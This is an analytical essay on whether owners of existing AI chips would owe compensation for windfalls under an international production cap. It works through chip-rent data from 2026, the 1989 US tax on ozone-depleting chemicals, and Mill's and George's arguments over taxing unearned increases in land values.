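# Whether Owners of Existing AI Chips Would Owe Compensation for Windfalls Under a Production Cap

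## What a cap on AI chips would give to those who already own them

AI chips are processors designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were developed from the chips that render video games, and the American company Nvidia designs the large majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. An H100, the Nvidia chip that people in the field use as a unit of measurement, cost about $31,000 in 2025. Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of these chips in data centres, and many owners rent theirs out by the hour.

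A production cap would be a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a period. No such cap is in force. Its advocates want to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, which need huge numbers of chips, so that regulators have time to test and control them. If governments agreed on a cap, the chips already in data centres would keep working while replacements became hard to get. The holders, meaning the people, firms or states that owned AI chips when the cap began, would grow richer through a rule they did not make. Nobody seems to have published an argument about whether they would owe some of that gain to others. States have faced the same question over land, oil, fish, gold and permits to pollute, and their record is the best guide available.

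### Why old chips would gain

A chip is worth roughly what it will earn. Say it rents for r in a given year and costs c to power, cool and house, and say its owner discounts future money at a yearly rate i. Its value today is then

V = Σ (rₜ − cₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ

added up over every year t in which the rent still covers the running cost. In ordinary times r falls quickly, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money and nobody will pay last year's price for the old ones. A cap interferes at exactly this point. Fewer new chips arrive, users who cannot get them bid for old ones, and r stays up. The chip also stays worth running for longer, so the sum has more years in it.

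The windfall is the difference between V with the cap and V without it. It comes from extra yearly income that economists call scarcity rent, meaning income that an asset earns only because nobody can supply more of it. Chips can earn something similar, which Alfred Marshall called "quasi-rent", in any boom while new factories are under construction, but competition removes the gain after the factories open. Under a cap, the factories would not be allowed to make the extra chips needed to meet demand.

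*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to a company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. A tax office would therefore know whom to bill for nearly four in five chips, but would have real trouble with the rest.

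### Two proposals on paper

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes the scheme closest to a literal production cap. Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance chip. Each country or bloc would then set quotas for its own manufacturers within an international agreement, and chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to the machines and design software it depends on. Authorities could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and existing stockpiles changed.

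They model the quotas on the yearly limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and on the coordination of oil output by OPEC, the exporters' cartel. The oil comparison is also apt for existing chips, because when OPEC holds back production, oil already in storage rises in price too. Their account of the quotas does not cover what would happen to the value of chips that people already own.

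*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the nearest thing to a legal text. It sets out a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have 120 days to place it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Monitors would track new chips from manufacture to installation, and production would halt whenever they could not do so, until tracking was possible.

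This plan sets no numerical cap and favours letting monitored production continue because the chips are useful. But one paragraph gives the coalition's Executive Council the power to limit total annual production, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion" in approved uses. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and list production caps as a feature of two, this plan and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

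The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairly gentle on owners. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work that way. For moves in the United States, they mention the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner just compensation. The draft has no provision requiring owners who gain to pay anyone else.

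It is hard to say whether chip holders would gain overall under this draft. It restricts research into better AI chips and chip manufacturing, which would remove the main reason old chips lose value. That alone could be worth a great deal to holders, on top of any gain from the cap. But the draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the computing used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, and would have inspectors keep chips switched off wherever they could not verify their use. A company that bought its chips to train frontier models might end up poorer, while one that rents out chips for running existing models could do very well. Strictly, the windfall is only the value the cap adds, but a holder hurt by the other rules would surely ask for those losses to count too. That seems reasonable, since the rules are related.

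### What rents did in 2026

Chip rents swung widely in 2026 without a cap anywhere. In May the think tank CNAS (2026) judged that chips were replacing electricity as the tightest limit on AI companies' computing power, and would probably remain so for at least a year because new factories take years to build. A cap set at or above the number of chips that factories can make would not worsen the current shortage. It would raise the value of existing chips only by limiting supply in later years, when the factories would otherwise have caught up with demand.

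The best public record of rents comes from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power that publishes an hourly price index for each main chip. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, dated 7 September 2026, gives figures for the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020 and which should have been growing obsolete. Its rent rose 20 percent between 1 March and 1 September. The share of listed A100s out on hire rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though the number on offer grew by 13 percent. A cap raises rents by holding supply down, but supply on the tracked platforms grew over this period, so demand must have raised the rents.

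The rent for the H100, released in 2022, rose faster still. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) uses Ornn's data to report a rent of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The rent probably rose because companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to the older model. A cap would raise rents for existing chips in the same way, but the shortage of new chips would be caused by a law instead of a manufacturing bottleneck.

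*Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026) shows that by late October every chip in Ornn's series rented for more than it had in January. It appeared in the newsletter of a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in good news about AI, though the underlying data are Ornn's. Sternstein also compared rents with a straight-line decline over six years, the life that many companies assume in their accounts. Rents were between 9 and 143 percent above that line. They took off in April; before then, the A100 and H100 had spent more time below the line than above it.

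Even the rental price of a chip at a given moment depends on how it is measured. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53. The two figures cover different samples and periods, and neither is the price of buying a chip.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which other outlets were citing by 1 December 2026, then described a sudden oversupply. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary from the Chinese news service Cailian Press, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Hourly rents fell less, with Ornn's figure for the B200, a Blackwell chip, down 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November.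 SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. 财联社 attributed the drop partly to more expensive financing, delays in building data centres and a new US export control order, which had left more chips on the American market. A government rule had therefore already reduced the value of these chips to their American owners.

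This complicates any clawback, meaning any tax, fee, price limit or forced sale that takes back a windfall. Suppose a cap had begun on 1 April 2026. An official who compared rents before and after would have attributed to the cap a rise caused by a boom in demand. If it had begun on 1 November, the same official would have seen rents fall and concluded that holders had gained nothing, even if rents would have fallen twice as far without the cap. A before-and-after comparison captures every change in the market, but the windfall is the difference between actual rents and what they would have been without the cap, which can't be observed.

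The baseline for measuring a windfall is an estimate of what the chips would have been worth without the cap. Accounting depreciation is convenient but looks like a poor basis for that estimate, because six-year straight-line depreciation would have shown a windfall for every holder in October 2026, when there was no cap. Prices for long contracts seem better, because they reflect what the market expected before the cap. Ornn's August figures put the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80 percent of the price of a one-month contract. For the H100 and H200 the ratio was between 44 and 60 percent, so the market expected the newer chips to lose value faster. But Ornn's analysts produce these figures, and it may not be possible to trade at them. The figures would also start to reflect the cap as soon as people expected one. And a baseline fixed in August would have missed November's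 slump, setting the no-cap value too high and the windfall too low.

### A thousand chips

In this invented example, a firm owns 1,000 AI chips, which it bought for $30,000 each. After a production cap comes into force, each chip is worth $36,000, when it would have been worth $15,000 without the cap.

| | Per chip | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Value now without the cap | $15,000 | $15 million |
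| Value now with the cap | $36,000 | $36 million |
| Gain over purchase price | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Gain over the no-cap baseline | $21,000 | $21 million |

The firm's windfall is $21 million, because the cap saved it from a $15 million loss and added a $6 million gain. The firm would probably prefer to count only the gain, which is the difference between the $30 million it paid and the $36 million its assets are worth. An ordinary capital gains tax would also use that difference, leaving aside any depreciation the firm had already claimed.

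Measuring gains against purchase price also gives strange results when two holders paid different amounts. If a second firm bought identical chips during a shortage, at $40,000 each, it has lost $4 million by this measure, while the first firm has gained $6 million, even though the cap had the same effect on both. The measure also leaves out any rent the chips have already brought in, which may have repaid much of the outlay before the cap arrived.

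One of the two terms in the larger figure, the $15,000, is a guess. It is what a three-year-old chip would be worth without the cap if it lost value evenly over six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) puts the physical life of these chips at seven to nine years, compared with six in company accounts and three according to pessimists. With a nine-year life, the chip would still be worth $20,000 without the cap, and the windfall would drop to $16 million. With a three-year life, it would be worth nothing, and the windfall would be the full $36 million. A firm facing a clawback would hire experts to argue for nine years. I expect most disputes over any real clawback to be about this baseline, and much less about the principle.

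The gain may also exist only on paper. A firm that uses its chips for its own products receives no money when they rise in value, and if it wants to grow, it must pay more for the next thousand. A later purchaser who buys at $36,000, after the cap has raised the price, has no windfall because the gain went to the seller. If a startup had rented the 1,000 chips for five years at a fixed rate before the cap, it would benefit from the scarcity until the lease ended and could profit by subletting. Subletting is a realistic possibility, since The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes a market in which developers already rent out capacity they have rented from others.

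Most American proposals to tax AI are not aimed at windfalls to chip owners. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, called in October 2025 for a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. A windfall profits tax on AI companies would come closer, but it would tax profit above some normal level, whatever the reason for the excess. An AI developer that rented all its chips from others could owe a large sum even though the cap had only raised its costs. The firm in the example could hold a $21 million windfall and owe nothing if its business was losing money.

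### What the firm might owe

The $21 million raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the firm owes anything, which is a matter of ethics. The second is whom it would owe. The customers who rent the existing chips have an obvious complaint, because they pay all of the extra rent. But so might the companies that can no longer buy chips, the manufacturers that may no longer make them, or the public in whose name the government acted. The third is whether a state may collect the money, which depends on constitutions and treaties. Answering the ethical questions does not settle the legal one, because a state may lawfully tax people who owe nobody anything in particular, and a firm may have a debt that no court would let the state enforce.

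Four arguments recur when states have to decide whether owners owe anything for a windfall. The first, from unearned increment, is that when an asset rises in value through no act of its owner, the rise belongs at least partly to the community that caused it. The second, from desert, is that people have no moral claim to profit from an emergency measure if they did nothing to merit the profit. Owners reply that they risked their money, and that investors who bear unexpected losses should keep unexpected gains. They also appeal to reliance, arguing that they bought, borrowed and planned under the existing rules and that it is unfair for a state to change those rules afterwards.

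## The cap on CFC production and the US tax on its windfalls

The closest precedent for a cap on AI chips followed by a clawback is the limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the US tax that followed it. CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that industry once used to cool refrigerators and cars, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987 more than two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits each country's CFC production. Two years later the US Congress taxed CFCs, partly because the limit would make their producers richer.

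### A cap with free permits

The original Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Hembra (1989), a director at Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, described the timetable to a House subcommittee in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*. Each country had to hold its CFC production at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level by June 1994 and 50% by June 1999. The same limits applied to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), negotiators limited both so that no region's industry would gain an unfair advantage. They soon tightened the timetable, and in 1992 agreed that developed countries would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995, apart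 from a few essential uses.

The treaty counts each chemical by its weight multiplied by an ozone-depletion factor. The factor is 1 for the common coolant CFC-12 and 0.8 for the solvent CFC-113, so a country could give up a pound of CFC-12 and make a pound and a quarter of CFC-113 instead. A chip cap would need a similar factor for each type of chip, since an A100 and a Blackwell chip do very different amounts of computation.

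Each government decided who could produce under its national limit. In August 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave free, tradable allowances to the five American producers and several importers, in proportion to their 1986 business. This was grandfathering, which means letting existing holders or users of something keep it on the old terms when a new limit begins. The EPA had considered an auction and a fee, but chose free quotas because they controlled supply directly, were easy to run with so few firms, let the firms trade and were "clearly lawful", which it could not say of the alternatives. It conceded that a handful of companies might make large windfalls.

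Free allowances continued despite the arguments that followed. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Stratospheric Ozone Protection*, show that Congress kept the 1986 baseline for these chemicals when it wrote a faster phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) set up tradable allowances for HFCs, another family of coolants, some of which had replaced CFCs. ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025* reports that most of those allowances are still based on each firm's three highest-volume years between 2011 and 2019. European governments made a similar choice with carbon permits.

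### The size of the windfall

EPA officials thought that CFC makers could gain $7.2 billion from the price rises that the cuts would cause. The Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported the figure in 1988 without a range or a time period, so it is hard to tell how much the makers would have gained each year. The total was still large for the industry, at about fourteen times American companies' 1987 CFC sales of a little over $500 million.

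Du Pont, the world's largest producer, said it expected no windfall. Its spokesman, Joseph Steed, argued that charges would slow the search for substitutes. But research budgets were modest compared with the EPA's estimate of the windfall. According to Hembra, Du Pont spent just over $30 million on alternatives in 1988, and its competitor Allied-Signal planned to spend more than $250 million over ten years. The EPA feared that the windfall itself would slow the search, because firms would have less reason to replace CFCs if they earned more from each pound as supplies shrank.

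The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected on different grounds. Its attorney David Doniger called it intolerable that the companies that had damaged the ozone layer should profit from the rules meant to save it. This argument about what the companies deserved is fairly strong, since CFC makers had sold the harmful product for decades. It would be weaker against most chip holders. A hospital network that bought chips to read X-rays has done nothing to make a cap necessary, though a developer racing to train the largest models might have.

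Economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator, were less sure that a windfall would appear. The FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) lists three conditions that would shrink it. Smaller output might raise the cost of each pound. Firms that had to stop production might be left with plants they could not use for anything else. Customers might switch to other products as soon as prices rose, which would limit the increase. The staff had no information on whether any of these conditions held for CFCs. For chips, the first two would reduce manufacturers' gains but not those of holders, who have already paid for their chips and need no factory. Only the third would protect the public from paying holders more, and demand for computing in 2026 gives little reason to count on it.

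The FTC staff also defined a windfall as a valuable right that the government grants to a firm without being paid for it. CFC producers received such a right, because nobody could make the chemicals without an allowance. A chip holder receives no allowance and keeps using what it already owns. Charging a CFC producer therefore looks like selling a permit, while charging a chip holder looks more like taxing property. The difference would narrow if an agreement also required holders to have official permission to run their chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to doing.

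### Why the EPA could not simply charge for permits

By 1989 the EPA was considering two ways to recover the windfall. It could keep the free quotas and charge each producer a fee equal to some or all of its gain, or scrap the quotas and auction the right to produce. The FTC staff favoured an auction. To set a fee, the EPA would have to estimate what the quotas were worth, while in an auction the bidders would reveal the value of the right to produce. An auction would also give firms less reason to spend money lobbying for a bigger share.

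On 15 May 1989 Hembra told the subcommittee that it was uncertain whether the EPA could lawfully charge a fee or hold an auction. No statute expressly authorised either, so the agency would have to rely on its general powers, and the GAO's lawyers saw problems with relying on each of those powers.

A federal law on user charges lets agencies charge for a service or "thing of value". In a 1974 case about the communications regulator's fees for cable television companies, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly because a broad reading would have given agencies a power to tax. Several lower courts went further and held that a charge could not exceed what the service cost the government. On that view, the EPA could recover the cost of processing allowances but not their market value. The EPA could respond that each producer would receive an identifiable and perhaps measurable benefit, whereas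 some earlier cases involved whole industries, but it was unclear whether a court would accept this argument.

The EPA could instead call the charge a regulatory fee, which a court may allow if its main purpose is to regulate rather than raise money. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential licence fee on imported oil under a broadly worded national security statute. The EPA could make a similar argument, because the Clean Air Act gave it broad authority over anything that threatened the ozone layer. But in 1980 a federal district court struck down another fee under the national security statute, because it was really aimed at all gasoline and not at imports. The EPA had also told the public that free quotas were enough to meet the treaty's limits, so adding a fee later might look like a way to raise revenue. The EPA's best defence would have been that windfalls discouraged substitutes.

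An auction carried a different risk because it had no clear legal precedent. Federal agencies auction things the government owns, such as timber and drilling rights on public land, but the GAO knew of no court decision on auctioning a private firm's right to keep making its own product. If a court voided the auction, every allowance sold in it would be in doubt, and the United States might exceed its treaty limits while officials decided who could produce. The GAO saw this as a reason for caution. A fee struck down in court would have been much easier to undo, since the quotas would remain in force.

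Hembra advised Congress to legislate. If Congress thought the windfalls worth recovering, it should explicitly authorise a fee or auction, and it might set aside some of the money for research into substitutes. If it thought the EPA's worries were baseless, it might need a law to stop the agency from trying to recover the windfalls. This advice concerned an agency's powers, not the constitutional limits on taxes. It applies directly to chips, because a statute that let a regulator cap production would not necessarily let it charge anyone for the resulting windfalls, so it would be safest to settle that question when the cap is enacted.

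### The tax of 1989

Congress passed a tax later that year. It took effect on 1 January 1990, and Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article published by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains how it worked. For most of the chemicals, the tax on each pound was

tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The base rate rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $1.67 in 1992. That year Congress doubled it to $3.35 for 1993, with further increases of $1.00 in 1994, $1.00 in 1995 and 45 cents in every later year. The tax in 1993 was therefore $3.35 on a pound of CFC-12 and $2.68 on a pound of CFC-113. Manufacturers and importers owed the tax when they first sold or used the chemical. Recycled chemicals were exempt because they had usually been taxed already. Chemicals entirely consumed in making something else were also exempt.

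Congress taxed imported products as well as the chemicals themselves, because otherwise a foreign computer maker could have cleaned its circuit boards with untaxed CFC-113 and undercut American rivals. Importers paid according to the amount of each chemical in a product or used to make it. A government table listed typical amounts, such as 0.0357 pounds of CFC-113 for a laptop, which came to about ten cents of tax in 1993. Importers who could prove that their supplier used less paid less. For products not in the table, the tax was usually 1 percent of their value.

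Lawmakers gave exports a limited exemption, partly for diplomatic reasons. Countries outside the treaty might have built their own CFC factories if American supplies had become expensive, and lawmakers hoped that cheaper supplies would encourage those countries to join.

The last part, the floor stocks tax, matters most for existing chips. It applies to goods already in stock on the day a new tax or rate begins. Each 1 January, anyone holding CFCs for sale or for use in manufacturing owed the difference between the new rate and the old one. The original makers and importers were exempt because they would pay the full new rate when they sold or used their stock. In 1993 the floor stocks tax was $1.68 a pound for most CFCs, due on 30 June, and holders of less than 400 pounds owed nothing. The IRS's *Final Regs Relating to Taxes on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1995) confirms that the charge recurred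 every January after 1989.

Without the floor stocks tax, a distributor could have filled a warehouse in December at the old tax rate and sold the stock in January at a price that reflected the new one. Legislatures usually impose floor stocks taxes to prevent such hoarding, but the taxes also take money from people who merely happened to have stock when the law changed.

The ozone tax raised about $580 million in 1992 and $757 million in 1993. The IRS compiled a detailed breakdown for the first time in 1993:

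| Tax in 1993 | Businesses filing | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sold or used by makers and importers | 197 | $629.2 million | 83.1% |
| Imported products | 533 | $80.1 million | 10.6% |
| Floor stocks | 1,032 | $47.8 million | 6.3% |

More businesses filed for the floor stocks tax than for the other two taxes combined. Their average bill was about $46,000, compared with more than $3 million for makers and importers of the chemicals. A tax on existing goods can evidently work, but it involves many small taxpayers relative to the revenue it raises.

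### Whether Congress was after windfalls

A tax on CFCs can capture windfalls or discourage use, depending on how its rate compares with the scarcity rent. Suppose a pound of CFCs costs $1 to make and buyers will pay $3 for the last pound the cap allows. Producers then earn a scarcity rent of $2 a pound. A tax of $1.37 comes out of that rent and leaves the price at $3, because producers are already charging all that buyers will pay. A tax of $3.35 exceeds the rent, so producers would cut output below their quotas until the price rose to $4.35, and use would fall below the cap.

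The executive branch proposed a charge on CFC production to address windfalls, not simply to make CFCs more expensive. Its budget for 1990, which Hembra quotes, proposed charging market value for production rights so that the revenue would go to the Treasury "for the benefit of the general public" instead of to producers. It expected to raise $400 million in the first year. The same passage repeats the EPA's concern that windfalls would discourage substitutes.

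Congress chose a tax instead of the permit fees or auctions suggested in the budget. Revenue was clearly part of the tax's appeal, since Congress put it in a budget law and the money went into the general fund, while most other environmental taxes of the period paid for cleaning up waste sites and oil spills.

The design of the tax gives mixed evidence on whether it was meant to capture windfalls. Its ozone weighting fits a tax meant to reduce pollution, but it also fits a windfall tax, because the cap used the same weights. An allowance for a pound of CFC-12 would cover more than a pound of CFC-113, so CFC-12's scarcity value per pound was higher in the same proportion. The discounts for some uses are harder to explain as windfall capture. In 1993 CFCs used in rigid foam insulation were taxed at about 25 cents a pound instead of $3.35. A producer's allowance is worth the same whatever the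 customer does with the chemical, so there would have been no reason to tax foam less if the only aim was to capture windfalls. Lawmakers were evidently worried about what some users would have to pay.

Boroshok reports two interpretations from the economic literature of the early 1990s. One is that the tax reduced CFC use below the treaty's limits, and the other is that it took profits producers would otherwise have kept. Each may be right for a different period. The 1989 proposal was probably meant mainly to recover windfalls, which fits the low early rates. The 1992 increase accompanied President George H. W. Bush's decision to phase out the chemicals sooner, and by then discouraging use seems to have mattered at least as much.

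### A floor stocks tax on a thousand chips

The firm in the earlier example owns 1,000 three-year-old chips, each worth $36,000 under a cap and $15,000 without it. Suppose that Congress taxes each new AI chip at $20,000 on its first sale and scales the rate for older models by computing power, much as the CFC tax used ozone factors. If the firm's chips do half the work of a new one, its floor stocks tax is

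$20,000 × 0.5 × 1,000 = $10 million

The firm's windfall was $21 million, so it keeps $11 million after tax. If the rate on new chips rises to $24,000 the following January, the firm owes another $2 million, because it is taxed only on the increase. It could not easily pass either bill on to its customers, who would already be paying as much as they are willing to.

An inspector can assess this tax by counting the firm's chips and looking up the model, without working out what they would have been worth without the cap. But the legislature has to estimate that value when it sets the rate, and a rate that is right for one forecast will be wrong for another. The tax takes 63 percent of the firm's windfall if chips normally last nine years, but only 28 percent if they last three. If demand slumps so far that the cap adds only $8,000 to the value of each chip, as happened in November 2026, the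 firm pays $2 million more in tax than it gained.

A tax copied word for word from the 1989 law would also miss nearly all the chips, because that law taxed only stock held for sale or for further manufacturing. The owner of an office building paid nothing on the coolant in its air conditioner, even though scarcity had made that coolant more valuable too. Chips running in a data centre would be untaxed for the same reason. A useful law would have to cover equipment in use. It could exempt small owners, as the CFC tax did, perhaps those with fewer than 16 H100s, the threshold Scher and colleagues chose for their inspections.

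### Where chips differ from CFCs

CFCs are mostly used once, so a distributor can sell a drum at the higher price and pay the tax from the proceeds. A chip's owner earns the windfall over years, through rents that nobody can predict. A lump sum due within six months might force the owner to borrow against income that never arrives, for example if governments lift the cap early. A yearly charge on each working chip would work better for chips, because legislators could adjust it as rents changed and end it along with the cap. The disadvantage, which owners would point out, is that legislators could also raise the charge whenever they needed money.

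Chips also stay in use long enough to change hands. A floor stocks tax falls on whoever holds the chip on 1 January, even a later purchaser who had no windfall. The CFC tax reduced this problem because its rates were published years in advance. A buyer who knows that a $2,000 tax is coming will offer about $2,000 less, so the seller who had the windfall bears the tax. Buyers can't lower their offers to account for an increase they don't expect.

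The biggest difference is where the gain arises. Most of the CFC windfall came from the right to keep producing, and the stocks in other hands were small. In 1993 the floor stocks tax on CFC-12 raised $33.7 million, which at $1.68 a pound implies about 20 million pounds. Makers and importers paid around $470 million in tax on CFC-12 at $3.35 a pound, which implies about 140 million pounds. Distributors and manufacturers were therefore holding roughly seven weeks' supply, not counting those with too little to be taxed. By contrast, the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips took years to produce, and nearly all of them would still be working when a cap began.

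The 1989 law is therefore better support for charging chipmakers, who would receive valuable quotas, than for charging chip owners. It still offers a smaller precedent for charging owners, since Congress collected tax from a thousand businesses on goods they had already bought, because of a change in the law that they had not made.

### Payment across borders

The US Treasury kept all the revenue from the American tax, although the treaty also imposed costs on countries that had hardly used CFCs. The Protocol's members addressed those costs separately in 1990, when they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund according to the scale used for United Nations dues. It covers the agreed extra costs to developing countries of giving up the chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. Each group of countries has seven seats on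 the committee that runs the fund. The OECD counted this financing mechanism among the treaty's four main innovations in environmental law.

If chip holders owed compensation, the fund's example suggests they would owe it to countries that must accept a limit after others have benefited from growth without one. For chips, those would be countries that had few when the cap began and could no longer catch up. But the fund does not redistribute windfalls. A rich country pays even if it has no CFC industry, and a developing country receives money based on its costs, not on anyone's profits. A chip fund could follow the same rule, which would avoid the argument over baselines. It could also be financed by a tax on holders, in which case the countries with the most chips would contribute the most.

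Developing countries also received other concessions. Those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to meet the limits, and producers elsewhere could exceed their own limits by up to 15 percent to supply them. Extra supply helps the countries that receive it and also lowers the scarcity rent. A similar allowance for chips would be harder to grant, because every additional chip, wherever it was installed, would weaken a cap meant to restrain the most powerful AI systems. Giving developing countries money, or access to computers that inspectors already monitor, would not weaken the cap.

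## Mill, George and Britain's taxes on rising land values

Congress taxed CFC makers without settling why anyone else was entitled to their gains. The fullest attempt to answer that question comes from an older debate about land. As Britain's towns grew in the nineteenth century, fields on their edges rose to many times their old price without any effort by their owners. Economists call such a rise an unearned increment. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and economist, wanted the state to tax increases after a fixed date. Henry George, an American journalist, wanted it to take the whole rent of land without compensating the owners. Parliament passed four taxes on rising land values between 1910 and 1976, all milder than George's plan, and later repealed them all.

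### Mill's line between old gains and new ones

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, Mill imagined a kind of income that kept growing "without any exertion or sacrifice on the part of the owners". He argued that if the state took the growth as it arose, it would take nothing from anybody. It would only give the public new wealth that would otherwise have gone to one class. Rent was such an income, he said, because landlords grew richer "in their sleep, without working, risking, or economizing".

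Mill did not want inspectors to go from estate to estate measuring increases. Nobody could tell how much of a rise in one landlord's rents came from the growth of the country and how much from drains and barns that the landlord had paid for. So the state would first value all the land and exempt that value. Some years later it would estimate how far land had risen in general, perhaps from the price of farm produce, and set a tax well below the estimate to allow for mistakes. If V₀ is the market value of land on the starting date and Vₜ its later value without new improvements, the most that Mill would let the state take is

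Vₜ − V₀

Mill chose the starting date to meet the objection that English land buyers had for a century paid for the prospect of rising rents as well as for the rents themselves, and that Parliament had never hinted at a special tax. He thought the state had always had a right to these gains but had let people rely on its silence. He would therefore exempt all past gains and guarantee owners the current market price, which already reflected whatever future gains buyers expected.

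Mill campaigned for the idea as chairman of the Land Tenure Reform Association. Its pamphlet, *Programme of the Land Tenure Reform Association, with an Explanatory Statement* (1871), called for the state to tax away all or "a great part" of the future unearned increase in rent. In his statement, reprinted in his collected works as *Land Tenure Reform*, Mill proposed to protect owners by letting any who disliked the tax sell their land to the state, immediately or at any later time. The state would pay the original valuation and for any improvements made since.

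Mill meant this option to protect owners from excessive taxes, but they could have used it if their land fell in value for any reason. It therefore answers a common objection to taxing unearned gains, that a state that takes them should also compensate owners for unearned losses. Mill's plan would have done so, probably at great expense. *The Lloyd George Land Taxes* (Douglas 2011) describes how cheap imports of grain and then meat pushed down English farm rents from the 1880s. If Parliament had adopted Mill's plan in 1871, the state might have had to buy a large part of the English countryside at prices from before the fall.

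In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the Cambridge philosopher Sidgwick thought it more plausible to recover unearned gains where prices moved mainly in one direction, and pointed out that better transport could more than cancel the rise in farmland prices. AI chip prices also tend to move in one direction, but they usually fall. If the Treasury promised to buy chips back at an old price, owners would sell it their obsolete ones.

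Suppose the cap began when the firm's 1,000 chips were a year old and worth $25,000 each. Two years later they are worth $36,000 with the cap and $15,000 without it. If governments then lifted the cap and the price fell to $15,000, Mill's option would let the firm sell its chips to the state for $25 million, $10 million more than they were worth, because they had aged. The firm would also have kept two years of rent. While the cap remained, Mill's fixed baseline would understate the firm's gain. Measured from $25,000, the gain is only $11 million, although the cap has added $21 million to the chips' value. Land does not wear out, so Mill never had to choose between these two figures. For chips, both the baseline and any guarantee would have to fall each year.

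### George and the buyer who paid full price

George thought Mill had identified a great wrong but proposed to leave most of it in place. In "Claim of Land Owners to Compensation", a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that nobody made the land and that the community creates its rent, so the rent belongs to the community. Mill had written that landowners had a right only to the rent of their land or compensation for its sale value. George asked why they had a right to either if the land belonged to the people.

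George also denied that the passage of time had settled the matter. He saw rent as a robbery repeated every day, unlike the theft of a horse, because it comes out of what people are producing now. Ending it would therefore take nothing that owners were entitled to keep. He pointed out that under the common law, as he described it, someone who bought land in good faith would lose it if a court found that it belonged to someone else, along with any house they had built on it. George's own proposal was gentler, since it let owners keep their buildings, crops and other improvements.

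George also objected that the market price of land already includes the increases buyers expect, so if the state guarantees owners that price, it can collect only increases beyond those. He conceded that Mill's plan "might be better than nothing".

Mill's and George's proposals would have treated someone who had paid full price for land differently. A hypothetical field that brings in £100 a year is worth £2,500 at 4 percent interest. A buyer who expects the rent to rise pays £3,000 for it, borrowing £2,000 from a bank. Mill would guarantee him the £3,000. George would tax away the £100 and every later increase, so the bare land would sell for almost nothing while the buyer still owed the bank £2,000.

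Arbuckle made this case in *Essays on Economical Subjects* (1885). The descendants of the man who first seized the land could sell it and keep the money, while a comparatively innocent buyer lost everything and might still have a loan to repay. George answered in *Responding to Negative Views on What the Single Tax Would Accomplish* (1890) that his tax could only take future returns, and that the selling value of land was only an expectation of those returns. That is correct as economics, but it does little for the buyer, who paid for the expectation with money he had earned. In a later chapter of *Progress and Poverty*, George also argued that production would grow so much that even large landowners would end up better off. If he was right, they had less to complain about, but the buyer with the mortgage would have had to trust his prediction.

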